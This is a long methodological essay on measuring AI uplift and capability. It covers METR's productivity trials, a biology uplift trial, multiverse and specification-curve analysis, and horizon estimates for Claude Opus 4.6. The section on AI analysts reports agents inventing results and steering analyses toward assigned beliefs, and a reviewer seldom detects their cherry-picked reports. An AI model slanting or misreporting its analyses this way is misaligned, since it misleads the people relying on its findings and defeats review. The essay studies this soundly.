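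Unfinished tasks could also have biased the result. Developers did not finish seven tasks assigned to be done without AI. On METR's logarithmic scale, those seven would have had to take about 18 times as long as comparable finished tasks to eliminate the slowdown, which is implausible. But developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, including 11 that proved too hard. In the worst case, where all 24 had been assigned to be done without AI, the missing tasks would have needed to take only about 2.2 times as long. METR found no sign, in interviews or in its own review of the dropped tasks, that developers had dropped them because of the assigned condition.

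### Why METR distrusts its late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and a larger group of developers. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial's data are an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. For the returning developers, AI reduced task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

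Both intervals include zero, but the effect of AI may still have changed between the trials. The returning developers' ratio of time with AI to time without it was 31% lower than in the first trial, with an interval from about 5% to 50% lower if the two estimates are treated as independent. Random assignment happened only within each trial, so differences other than the AI tools could have contributed to this drop. The tasks and the pay also changed, and only ten of the original 16 developers returned.

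METR thinks developers probably benefit more from AI than they did in early 2025, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some developers declined to take part for similar reasons. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

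If developers withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the trial will underestimate the average saving, so METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound. This assumes that developers can tell where AI will help. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because developers expected AI to save time and it slowed them down. But their forecasts did help to identify the tasks better suited to AI. AI did not slow developers down in the third of tasks with the largest forecast savings, and the slowdown was larger where they expected less help. METR's view that the trial underestimates the saving is therefore plausible.

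Working on several tasks at once also made the times unreliable. Developers who used agents told METR that they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI. With an AI agent, the developer spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and works on something else during the 40 minutes that the agent needs. Counting the whole hour gives no saving, while counting only active time gives a saving of 67%.

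A more serious problem in the trial was that developers did not complete some of the tasks they submitted. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Because this happened after tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, it can bias the result even for the submitted tasks.

An independent analysis posted on a forum used METR's public data to explore how large the missing savings might be. It fitted a mixed model, which gives each developer their own usual speed and AI effect and pulls noisy individual estimates toward the average. The average saving was about 7%, compared with 6% in a simpler regression. The largest saving for any developer was about 25%.

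The analysis then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these had savings near the top of the observed range, which gave an overall saving of about 20%. This assumption is deliberately generous. The calculation models the missing developers on the one with the most favourable results in the data, and adds a bonus for tasks on which developers expected to save at least an hour, a cutoff the analyst chose because it produced a larger difference. The 20% figure illustrates how selection could matter, but it does not correct for selection, because the data contain no results for the missing tasks.

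### How much the missing tasks would have to change

A tipping-point analysis avoids guessing what the missing tasks were like. The analyst calculates what they would have to be like to change the conclusion, then judges whether that is plausible. Let *m* be the share of tasks that are missing. If the observed tasks have an average saving of 4%, an overall saving of 20% requires the missing ones to have an average saving of

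(0.20 − (1 − *m*) × 0.04) / *m*

With 30% of tasks missing, the required saving on those tasks is (0.20 − 0.028) / 0.30, or about 57%. With 40% missing, it is 44%. Because the observed saving for new developers is uncertain, the table also shows the required saving at each end of METR's interval.

| Share of tasks missing | If observed tasks save 4% | If they save 15% | If they take 9% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
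| 10% | Impossible | 65% | Impossible |
| 20% | 84% | 40% | Impossible |
| 30% | 57% | 32% | 88% |
| 40% | 44% | 28% | 64% |
| 50% | 36% | 25% | 49% |

AI cannot save more than 100% of the time a task takes, so with an observed saving of 4%, at least a sixth of all tasks would have to be missing for the overall saving to reach 20%. METR doesn't know what share of tasks is missing. It reports that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks. If all developers had the same number of tasks and 40% of them each withheld a third of theirs, about 13% of all tasks would be missing. That would be too few to raise the saving from 4% to 20%, although developers who refused to take part might add to the missing share.

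The calculation gives every task equal weight, whatever its length. If the missing tasks are three times as long as the others, a 30% share of tasks is a 56% share of working hours. Developers would then need to save only about 32% of their time on the missing tasks to save 20% of their total hours. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, as METR does, also changes the required savings, to about 48% with 30% of tasks missing and 39% with 40% missing.

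People do report time savings of this size. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, a saving of 67%. METR doubts that the savings are this large, partly because developers in its first trial overestimated theirs by about 40 percentage points. An equal error here would reduce 67% to 27%, well short of the 57% or 44% needed. However, the survey covered people's work in general, while developers expected AI to be especially useful on the withheld tasks. A 20% overall saving is therefore possible, but the trial's results don't justify reporting it as the likely figure.

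The survey also illustrates how time saved can overstate the benefit of AI. Its median answers for the increase in the value of people's work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Someone may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a day, but this shouldn't count as saving seven hours if they might never have built it without AI. Analysts therefore have to specify whether they are measuring time saved on the tasks people would have done anyway or on the tasks they choose once they have AI.

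### Giving everyone the same task

A better design can remove some of the bias that a tipping-point analysis only describes. METR has since tried giving all participants the same task, so that nobody can withhold the tasks best suited to AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 30 November 2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model.

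People with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. No participant had to work without AI, which should make recruitment easier. But without that comparison, the result doesn't show how much either model helps over no AI, and it can't be used to update the 19% or the 4%. The speed-up was also measured on only one task and at one level of performance. It might differ at the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after two hours, or on a task that gives AI less room to experiment by itself.

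### Hidden confounders when nobody randomizes

Many comparisons of people with and without AI are not randomized. A company may compare employees who chose to use AI with those who didn't, and adjust for their experience and type of work. Some other difference, such as motivation, could still explain the result. Two common methods calculate how strong such a hidden confounder would need to be to do so.

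The E-value applies to risk ratios, which compare how often something happens in two groups. For a ratio *RR* above 1, it is

*RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

Suppose AI users are 1.5 times as likely as others to finish a project. The E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. A yes-or-no confounder such as high motivation could explain away the whole difference if it were 2.4 times as common among AI users and made people 2.4 times as likely to finish. If either link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. An analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. If the interval starts at 1.1, that E-value is only 1.4.

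Cinelli and Hazlett's method applies to linear regression, including regressions on logarithms such as METR's. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both AI use and the outcome that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimated effect to zero. It is

½ × (√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²)

where *f* is the estimate divided by its standard error and then by the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom. If METR's 19% slowdown had come from developers who chose when to use AI, *f* would be about 0.14 and the robustness value about 13%. A confounder that explained less than 2% of the remaining variation in both would be enough to make the slowdown statistically insignificant. In the actual trial, the coin flip rules out such confounders apart from chance imbalances.

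Analysts can compare the required strength with that of a variable they measured, for example by asking whether a hidden confounder could plausibly be as influential as experience. This helps only if the measured variable is a sensible benchmark. Cinelli and Hazlett's measures also assume that the linear regression summarizes the relationship well. The E-value doesn't require the confounder to take a particular form, but it doesn't show whether one of that strength exists. In their usual form, neither method accounts for withheld tasks or badly recorded times, so a reassuring value would not have resolved those problems in METR's second trial.

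### A biology trial with few successes

Uplift studies also inform judgments about the risk that AI could help people do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

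The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

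After seeing these results, they fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The model gives an 86% probability that AI makes success more likely.

The two analyses treat task difficulty differently. The main comparison doesn't need to model difficulty because everyone faced the same three tasks, but it ignores partial success. Someone who grows cells and assembles DNA but fails to produce a virus counts the same as someone who achieves nothing. The hardest tasks therefore mostly determine the result.

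The Bayesian model includes a separate difficulty and AI effect for each task, and a skill level for each participant. It estimates the AI effects together, so estimates for tasks with little data draw partly on data from the others. This method, called partial pooling, lets the cell-growing task contribute much more, because 69% of people with AI and 55% of those without it succeeded there. The estimate of 1.4 is for a hypothetical new participant and task drawn from the same kind of population. With only five tasks, that prediction depends considerably on the assumption that their AI effects are similar.

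The later estimate doesn't overturn the main result, because the two measure different quantities and are compatible. The Bayesian interval includes 1 and lies almost entirely within the interval for the main outcome. For the whole three-task sequence, the same model gave an estimate of 1.3 instead of 1.4, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Changing the model moved the central estimate from a small disadvantage to a modest advantage, but neither model establishes the direction of the effect. Hong and colleagues also chose the Bayesian analysis after the main one proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned test with the same interval.

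Hong and colleagues' four candidate models gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. They warn that they can't cleanly separate the effect of AI on one task from task difficulty, timing and participants' choices about what to attempt. For instance, participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. Comparing only the people who reached that stage would repeat the mistake of adjusting for something that happened after assignment. More people reached it with AI, and the extra people may have been less skilled, which would make AI look less useful for producing a virus.

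The choice of which participants to include also changes whether the result on the cell-growing task is statistically significant. Among all participants, the people with AI were 1.25 times as likely to succeed, with a p-value of 0.059. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the ratio was 1.28 and the p-value 0.025. The estimated effect hardly changed, but only the second p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Attendance came after assignment to the groups, so the analysis of all participants is safer. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit from AI, and two-sided tests would give values about twice as large.

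## Running the alternatives together and reading the result

Analysts often test one choice at a time. They swap the curve and refit, then restore the original curve, drop the public tasks and refit again. These checks can't show the effect of making two reasonable changes together, so analysts have to run the combinations.

*Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) uses the name "multiverse analysis" for repeating an analysis with every combination of reasonable choices and examining all the results. Steegen et al. demonstrated the method on two published psychology studies of how fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes. The original researchers had reported that the effect differed between single women and women in relationships. They had to decide, for instance, which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile and whom to exclude.

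Where possible, Steegen et al. took alternatives for these choices from the same researchers' other papers. After removing contradictory combinations, they had 120 versions of the first study's data and 210 of the second's. The first study's published result on religiosity had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a p-value below 0.05.

The full set of results also helped to trace the problem to one answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. In the second study, the result for social attitudes was nearly always significant if women who gave this answer were counted as single, and not significant if they were counted as in a relationship. Steegen et al. recommend a clearer question, which would have removed the choice of how to classify them and cut the two sets to 40 and 70 versions.

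### The procedure

The same method works for an AI evaluation.

1. Fix the claim and its threshold. "Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon above 8 hours" is true or false in each specification, while "Opus 4.6 is highly capable" is too vague to check.
2. List the choices that could affect the result, such as the tasks, difficulty measure, curve, budget and scoring rule, with the alternatives for each.
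3. Sort the alternatives. Keep the equally good ways to answer the question, drop the weaker ones, and set aside any that answer a different question.
4. Record the headline specification and the alternatives before seeing any results.
5. Run every combination that makes sense, and keep a list of those that fail to run.
6. Compare systems within each specification.
7. Find the choice that moves the result most, by comparing specifications that differ only in that choice.

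Recording the headline specification in advance stops the analyst from picking the most favourable result. The other specifications are still needed because, as Steegen et al. point out, a choice made early can be just as arbitrary. *Making Uncertainty Visible* recommends recording the alternatives too, since selecting them gives the analyst another way to influence the outcome. If the full set is impractical to run, it suggests concentrating on the few most important choices.

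The list of failures matters because researchers often change a setting when a model won't run and rarely report the change, so readers see only the combinations that worked.

Comparing systems within each specification can reveal a stable ranking that is not visible in their overall ranges. Suppose one specification gives system A a horizon of 12 hours and system B 10 hours, and another gives them 6 and 5. A's range of 6 to 12 hours mostly overlaps B's range of 5 to 10, but A's horizon is 20% longer in both specifications.

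### Sorting the alternatives

Under ICH E9(R1), an international guideline for clinical trials, researchers should define the estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, before they choose an analysis. A sensitivity analysis then estimates that quantity under different assumptions. If an analysis estimates another quantity, a different answer doesn't show that the original estimate was fragile.

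*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) treats two options as equivalent if they measure the thing of interest about equally well, estimate the same effect, and do so with similar precision. The table applies this approach to AI evaluations.

| Kind of alternative | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good way to answer the same question | A reliability ceiling of 99% or 99.5% on the success curve | Combine both in one set |
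| Weaker way to answer the same question | Ignoring developers' time forecasts in METR's first trial, which loses precision | Leave it out |
| Answer to a different question | Counting runs with cheating as successes instead of failures | Report it as a separate result |
| Unclear which option is better | Correcting task lengths for noise, or leaving them alone | Run a set for each and show them side by side |

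Uncertain cases are common. Short et al. (2026) note in *MultiCurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. An analyst could also abuse the sorting by labelling every inconvenient alternative as weak. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore want analysts to publish their reasons and evidence for each decision so that readers can dispute it.

They show how much it matters to sort the alternatives, using simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation raises depression by 0.20 in standardized units. They first combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for extreme values, without asking which made sense. The median of the 1,216 estimates was 0.01. Only 27% were statistically significant, some positive and some negative. A reader would probably have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

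After sorting, only 12 specifications remained, in two sets of six, one that controlled for fatigue and one that didn't. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation therefore tend to be more depressed, since something else has to account for their tiredness. Controlling for fatigue thus creates a spurious negative link between inflammation and depression, and the specifications that did so tended to give negative estimates. Del Giudice and Gangestad still kept a set with this control, because researchers with real data wouldn't know how the variables were connected and might reasonably think that inflammation causes depression partly by making people tired.

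### Specification curves and the joint test

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a related method, specification-curve analysis. It starts with the specifications that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant. A graph then shows their estimates from smallest to largest, with the choices that produced each estimate marked underneath. The paper's best-known example re-examines a claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the finding depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

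The method also includes a joint test of whether the whole set of results could have arisen by chance. In METR's first developer trial, for example, an analyst could randomly reassign the labels "AI allowed" and "AI not allowed" among the tasks, which would remove any connection between the labels and working time. Running every specification on the relabelled data, and repeating this many times, would show how often chance produces a median slowdown as large as the real one. The test is valid even though the specifications resemble each other, because they resemble each other just as much in the relabelled data.

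A low p-value from this test would be evidence of some effect, but it wouldn't show which estimate of its size is right. The test also can't obviously be applied to a claim such as "Opus 4.6 is above 8 hours", which has no labels to reassign. Steegen et al. didn't propose an overall verdict of this kind. They wrote that a multiverse analysis implies no threshold for calling an effect robust, though they suggested averaging the p-values as a first step toward a summary.

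### Sixteen estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

Barry's March note for METR contains enough figures for a small multiverse analysis. It gives noise-corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 under several curves, for all tasks and for private tasks alone. It also gives the percentage by which the correction changed each horizon, so we can calculate the uncorrected values. With METR's logistic curve and all tasks, the corrected horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, which is 36% below the original, so the original was 7.63 / 0.64, or about 11.9 hours. This matches METR's published 11 hours 59 minutes, apart from rounding.

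The table gives the 50% horizon in hours for each combination of four curves, two sets of tasks and two treatments of noise. Figures above 8 hours are in bold.

| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks, uncorrected | Private tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | **11.9** | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | **11.2** | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
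| Weibull | **11.2** | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with shared slope | **8.4** | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

"Above 8 hours" holds in 4 of the 16 cells, all of them uncorrected and based on all tasks. "Above 4 hours" holds in all 16. Rounding in Barry's percentages can't change either count.

Restricting the data to private tasks lowers the horizon by 23 to 40%, depending on the curve and the treatment of noise, and by 32% on average. The noise correction lowers it by 3 to 39%, and by 26% on average. Within a column, the lowest curve is 8 to 30% below the highest. The choice of tasks therefore changes the result most on average, but either private tasks or the noise correction is enough to overturn the eight-hour claim. Changing only the curve is not enough, since all four curves give more than 8 hours in the first column and less than 8 in the others.

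Barry also tried local regression, but its cells for the corrected 50% horizon are blank. After he added noise to the task lengths, some of the fitted curves never crossed 50%, so he couldn't calculate the correction. Anyone who publishes the grid should mention this fifth curve, because its failure is a sign of how little data there is at the longest task lengths.

The same choices can have the opposite effect on another claim. In 13 of the 16 cells, Barry's figures support the claim that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon exceeds one hour. The three exceptions all use private tasks without the noise correction. The correction raises the 80% horizon by 9 to 22% for three of the four curves, so it strengthens this claim while weakening the eight-hour one.

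### Why 4 of 16 is not a probability

The fraction 4 of 16 depends on how many cells the analyst includes, so it does not mean there is a 25% chance that the horizon is above 8 hours. The analyst could change the fraction without adding any evidence about Opus 4.6. Without the noise correction it would be 4 of 8, and without the private-task test as well it would be 4 of 4. Adding a second noise correction that gave much the same results as the first would make it 4 of 24.

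The 16 cells also aren't independent, because they all use the same system's runs on overlapping sets of tasks, and some of the methods are nearly the same. Adding a reliability ceiling to METR's logistic changes the horizon by only 3 to 7%, so agreement between those two rows adds little evidence.

Even when every cell in the grid agrees, each is a single estimate with its own sampling error. METR's confidence interval for the headline figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, so its lower end is about 40% of the estimate. If the same proportion applied to an estimate of 5.2 hours, the interval would start at about 2 hours. Barry didn't calculate intervals for the corrected horizons. The grid therefore shows that the conclusion "above 4 hours" doesn't depend on these three choices, but it doesn't establish that conclusion with 95% confidence.

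To turn a share of specifications into a probability, an analyst has to state how likely each specification is. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, do this explicitly with what they call an m-value. It is the probability that an analysis drawn from a stated distribution of sound analyses gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. For a reported result *t*, it is

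*m* = 2 × the smaller of *P*(result ≤ *t*) and *P*(result ≥ *t*)

METR's headline figure is the highest of the 16, so with equal weights its m-value is 2 × 1/16, or 0.125. If the analyst gave the headline specification half the total weight, its m-value would be 1. Either way, the m-value measures how unusual the headline result is among the chosen analyses, not the probability that the horizon is above 8 hours.

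### Padding the set with weak alternatives

The number of specifications that include a weak option grows quickly as choices are added. Five choices with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option is clearly better for each choice, only one of the 32 uses the better option every time, and an average over all of them mostly reflects specifications with at least one inferior option.

Del Giudice and Gangestad describe a study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The study measured well-being with many combinations of questions from longer questionnaires, including single questions. One full questionnaire has 25 questions and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in scores is signal and the rest is noise. A single question from it would have a reliability of about 0.14. The study included more than 15,000 of these shortened measures.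 Such noisy measures tend to make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) recount in *IPMAN* a dispute in political science over a much larger set of specifications. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in the field were not robust. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications had little justification and some violated the assumptions of regression. When she removed most of the unjustified ones, the estimates became more stable.

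Padding can also mislead in the other direction. Adding twenty slight variations of METR's logistic to the first column of the Opus 4.6 grid would raise the share of cells above 8 hours from 25% to about 67%.

### Choices that interact

When choices interact, the effect of one depends on the others. Starting from METR's headline of 11.9 hours, switching to the shared slope lowers the horizon by 30%, using only private tasks lowers it by 40%, and correcting for noise lowers it by 36%. If these effects were independent, making all three changes would give

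11.9 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.64 = 3.2 hours

The actual figure in the grid is 5.6 hours. An analyst who tested each choice separately and multiplied the effects would wrongly decide that the conclusion "above 4 hours" does not hold.

The changes overlap because they partly correct the same problem, which is that noise in the task lengths flattens the fitted curves. The shared slope apparently removes much of that distortion for Opus 4.6, and correcting for noise afterwards lowers the horizon by only 6%.

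Testing one choice at a time can also make a claim look too secure. The claim "above 6 hours" holds under every single change to the headline specification, where the lowest result is 7.2 hours. It fails in 5 of the 16 cells in the full grid, and all 5 combine private tasks with at least one other change.

### What a better fit can settle

Cross-validation can help rank the rows of the grid, because all four curves predict the same results on the same tasks. The shared slope predicted best in Barry's comparison, which is a reason to give it more weight or report it as the main result. The eight-hour claim would then hold only narrowly, at 8.4 hours, and only without the other two changes.

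The held-out test can't rank the columns in the same way. A curve fitted to private tasks and one fitted to all tasks are tested on different results, so a lower error might mean only that the private tasks are more predictable. The test also can't easily judge the noise correction, because the held-out tasks have noisy lengths as well. It measures how well a curve predicts results from recorded lengths, while the correction is meant to fit the true lengths. A corrected curve could therefore score worse even if its horizon were closer to the truth.

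Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation gives a clearer example of how a model can predict well but estimate an effect wrongly. Fatigue has a correlation of 0.65 with depression, so including it helps to predict who is depressed. But including it also moves the estimated effect of inflammation from positive toward negative, although the true effect is positive. The two explanations of fatigue's role imply the same relationships among the measured variables, so no test of fit on those data could show which is correct.

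Some choices depend on what the reader of the evaluation wants to know rather than on accuracy, so cross-validation can't settle them. Examples are whether a successful shortcut should count as a success and whether an attacker would use 2.5 million tokens or 50 million.

### What AI analysts did with the same data

Another way to find reasonable alternatives is to give one dataset to many researchers. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias, and nine did not. Such studies take months or years to organize, but in 2026 several groups used AI agents as the analysts instead.

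*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* covers nearly 5,000 analyses by four language models. The data came from the football study, METR's first developer trial and a long-running survey of American voters. Each analyst had to estimate a fixed quantity, which for METR's trial was the ratio of working time with AI to working time without it. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for problems such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. The rest still reached different conclusions. On METR's data, the analyses varied especially in how they modelled differences between developers, handled times of zero and adjusted for other variables.

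The researchers also assigned each analyst a viewpoint. Some received neutral instructions, others were told that the hypothesis was probably true or probably false, and the rest were told to search for supporting evidence. The share of analysts who judged the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical group and the group told most strongly to find support, with the largest gap on METR's data. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from the latter group, compared with 23% from the neutral group. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling analysts only that the hypothesis was probably true or false had a modest effect.

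Beliefs had a larger effect in the study by Miao and colleagues. They gave each of 160 agents one of two opposing beliefs about a question in politics, health, psychology or biology, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. On whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, the gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views who had used the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

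The gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents saw results and decided what to try next. It widened again when they chose which model to report. This repeated searching may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, although the two studies also used different models and instructions.

Reviewers mostly couldn't identify the slanted analyses. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports. Human experts checked 40 reports, and for 31 of them, most of the assigned experts found no major error. No single choice separated positive from negative results on immigration, but the combination of choices predicted the sign well. A reviewer who sees only the final report therefore has little chance of noticing that the author picked it from a hundred reports.

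*When AI Analysts Disagree* traces much of the spread in results to single choices. In the study, 150 agents used ten years of stock-trading data to test six hypotheses about how the market had changed. For trading volume, whether agents counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation between them. The middle half of all estimates of yearly growth spanned 10.7 percentage points, but at most 0.25 points among agents who made the same choice. Dollar volume and share volume are different quantities, so nearly all of this disagreement was about which question to answer.

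The agents' estimates hardly moved closer together after the agents received written reviews from other AI agents. The estimates converged much more after the agents read the five top-rated reports, mainly because the agents copied those reports. This agreement is therefore weak evidence that the shared answer is right.

Based on these results, the researchers divided the work among four agents, consistent with the procedure above. The first lists the possible choices in a published paper, the second rates their validity before anyone has calculated an estimate, the third runs the valid combinations, and the fourth checks the work. In three of the ten papers they tested, the second agent rated the paper's own main choice as invalid. Rating the choices first makes it harder to drop an alternative because of its result, but the ratings are still judgments that people may dispute. In the trading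 study, AI agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had, so people should add alternatives that the agents miss.

### Showing which choices matter

Linde and colleagues criticize the two most common ways of displaying multiverse results. A density plot shows how often each estimate occurs, but not the choices behind it. Its peak looks like the most probable answer, although it may only be where the analyst included the most variations. A specification curve shows the choices, but it becomes unreadable when there are many specifications. For this reason, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson plotted only 250 of the 1,728 specifications in their hurricane analysis. Readers also struggle to see interactions between choices, because they have to match combinations of marks across hundreds of columns.

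Linde and colleagues propose a decision tree that keeps only the most influential choices. A table can show all 16 estimates for Opus 4.6, but a tree would make it easier to see what puts an estimate above or below 8 hours. The first branch would separate private tasks, where every estimate is below 8 hours, from all tasks. The second would divide the estimates for all tasks into corrected ones, which are also below 8 hours, and uncorrected ones, which are above. The tree would omit the choice of curve, because it never changes which side of 8 hours an estimate falls on once the other two choices are fixed.

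## Reporting a conclusion that changes

An evaluation's summary usually gives one number, while the grid of alternative estimates goes into an appendix that few people read. If a reasonable alternative estimate would change the conclusion, the summary should report that estimate next to the number.

### What belongs beside the headline figure

Readers need five pieces of information to judge how far they can rely on a headline figure.

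1. The claim, worded so that it can be true or false, with the tasks, budget and scoring rule it covers.
2. The headline specification and when the analyst chose it.
3. The range of estimates from reasonable alternatives, given separately from the confidence interval and from answers to different questions, such as METR's horizons of 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules.
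4. The choice that changes the verdict, or a statement that none of the tested choices did.
5. Any decision that depends on the verdict.

For Claude Opus 4.6, all five fit into a short paragraph:

> Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, with cheating counted as failure (95% interval: 5 to 66 hours). The estimate uses the type of curve that METR had already used for earlier systems. Fifteen alternative analyses give 5.2 to 11.2 hours. The estimate is above 8 hours only if the analysis includes public tasks and doesn't correct for noise in the task lengths. No safeguard depends on the 8-hour threshold.

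The appendix can then hold the full grid, the reasons for leaving alternatives out and the combinations that failed to run.

Readers may overlook an interval even when it is printed next to the estimate. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon and its very wide interval in a single sentence, yet one of the original paper's main authors complained in a METR note that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. He also listed the conclusions he still stood by, so readers know which uses of the number are safe.

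### Wording for four kinds of change

When alternatives change the size of a result but not its direction, the analyst can state the direction and give the size as a range. Zhu's six estimates of how fast AI prices fell at constant capability could read:

> Quality-adjusted AI prices fell in all six analyses. The central estimates of the decline range from 29% to 59% a year, and our planned analysis gives 40%. Two of the six intervals include zero.

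Without the last sentence, the agreement would look stronger than it is.

If the conclusion reverses under an alternative that is just as good, the analyst has no verdict to report. Giving the preferred result in the headline and the other in a footnote would hide this. The wording should start with the disagreement:

> We cannot say whether Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is above 8 hours. With the same slope for all systems, we estimate 8.4 hours using the recorded task lengths and 7.9 hours after correcting them for noise. We have no strong reason to prefer either estimate.

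If only a weaker alternative reverses the conclusion, the analyst can keep the verdict but should disclose the exception and explain why it is weaker. The explanation should convince someone who hasn't seen the result. Zhu's headline method fits regressions to overlapping 13-month windows, and two of his alternatives use 25-month windows, which leave only six months of price changes to measure. A suitable wording would be:

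> Quality-adjusted prices fell in 13 of our 15 registered analyses. They rose slightly in the two with 25-month windows, which measure only January to July 2026. We give these two little weight because six months is too short to estimate a yearly rate reliably.

The analyst then has to apply the same standard to short series that support the argument. A sceptic might also reply that prices really did stop falling in 2026. Running the 13-month version over the same six months would help show whether the difference comes from the window or the period.

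A corrected error needs different treatment, because the old figure is wrong and doesn't belong in the range of alternatives. When METR removed an unjustified penalty from its curve-fitting code in March 2026, it could have summarized the change like this:

> These estimates replace those we published earlier. Our code had pulled every slope toward zero without good reason. Correcting this lowers the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changes those of earlier systems less.

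Calling a change of judgement a "correction" would mislead readers in the opposite way, since other analysts might still reasonably prefer the original choice.

### How Zhu's conclusions changed

Zhu published one version of his price study dated 1 September 2026 and a revised one in November, so readers can compare them. The November version reports all six combinations of benchmark set and error treatment, along with 15 analyses that Zhu had registered before estimating anything. It leaves out some other possible combinations. For example, it reports the 25-month windows only with all ten anchor benchmarks. Zhu also lists six departures from his plan, three made before the affected estimates and three during the revision.

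The most important departure was dropping the last month of data. In September, the series ran to August 2026 and showed the logarithm of price falling by 0.73 a year, which is a 52% decline in price. In November, Zhu ended the series in July, and the fall shrank to 0.51 a year, or 40%. Together, the two rates imply that the index fell by about a third in August alone.

That fall is suspicious because Zhu took most of August's prices from live web pages but earlier prices from archived copies, and he recorded listings from different sources as different products. Only 9 of July's 295 listings continued into August. Among the 203 models he could match across sources, the median price change was zero.

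Before inspecting the August change, Zhu set a rule for deciding whether to keep the month. By that rule, August should have stayed in, because the calculation attributed 12% of the change to newly observed models. Zhu excluded August anyway because this kind of calculation can't explain a change when nearly every listing is new. It attributed −102% of the change to all the new listings together, which is not a meaningful share.

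His reasons for dropping August are convincing, and doing so made his own headline estimate smaller. But he made the decision after seeing the data, as he discloses. He also publishes the estimate with August included, 0.73, which readers who prefer the original rule can use.

The same month also determines whether the 25-month windows are exceptions. For the simpler of the two, the September version's figures imply a decline of about 0.65 a year, while the November version shows a rise of 0.06. Testing the end date and the window length separately would not have revealed this difference.

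Zhu's conclusion about the price of a completed task changed more. That price depends on the cost of a token and the number of tokens a model uses, and reasoning models use many. In the September abstract, Zhu wrote that the buyer's price per task had "stopped falling", based on an estimated rise of 0.47 a year (interval −0.45 to 1.39). The estimate used a seven-month window, which Zhu had selected by a rule stated in advance. With a 13-month window, the price fell by 0.92 a year, though that series covered only five months.

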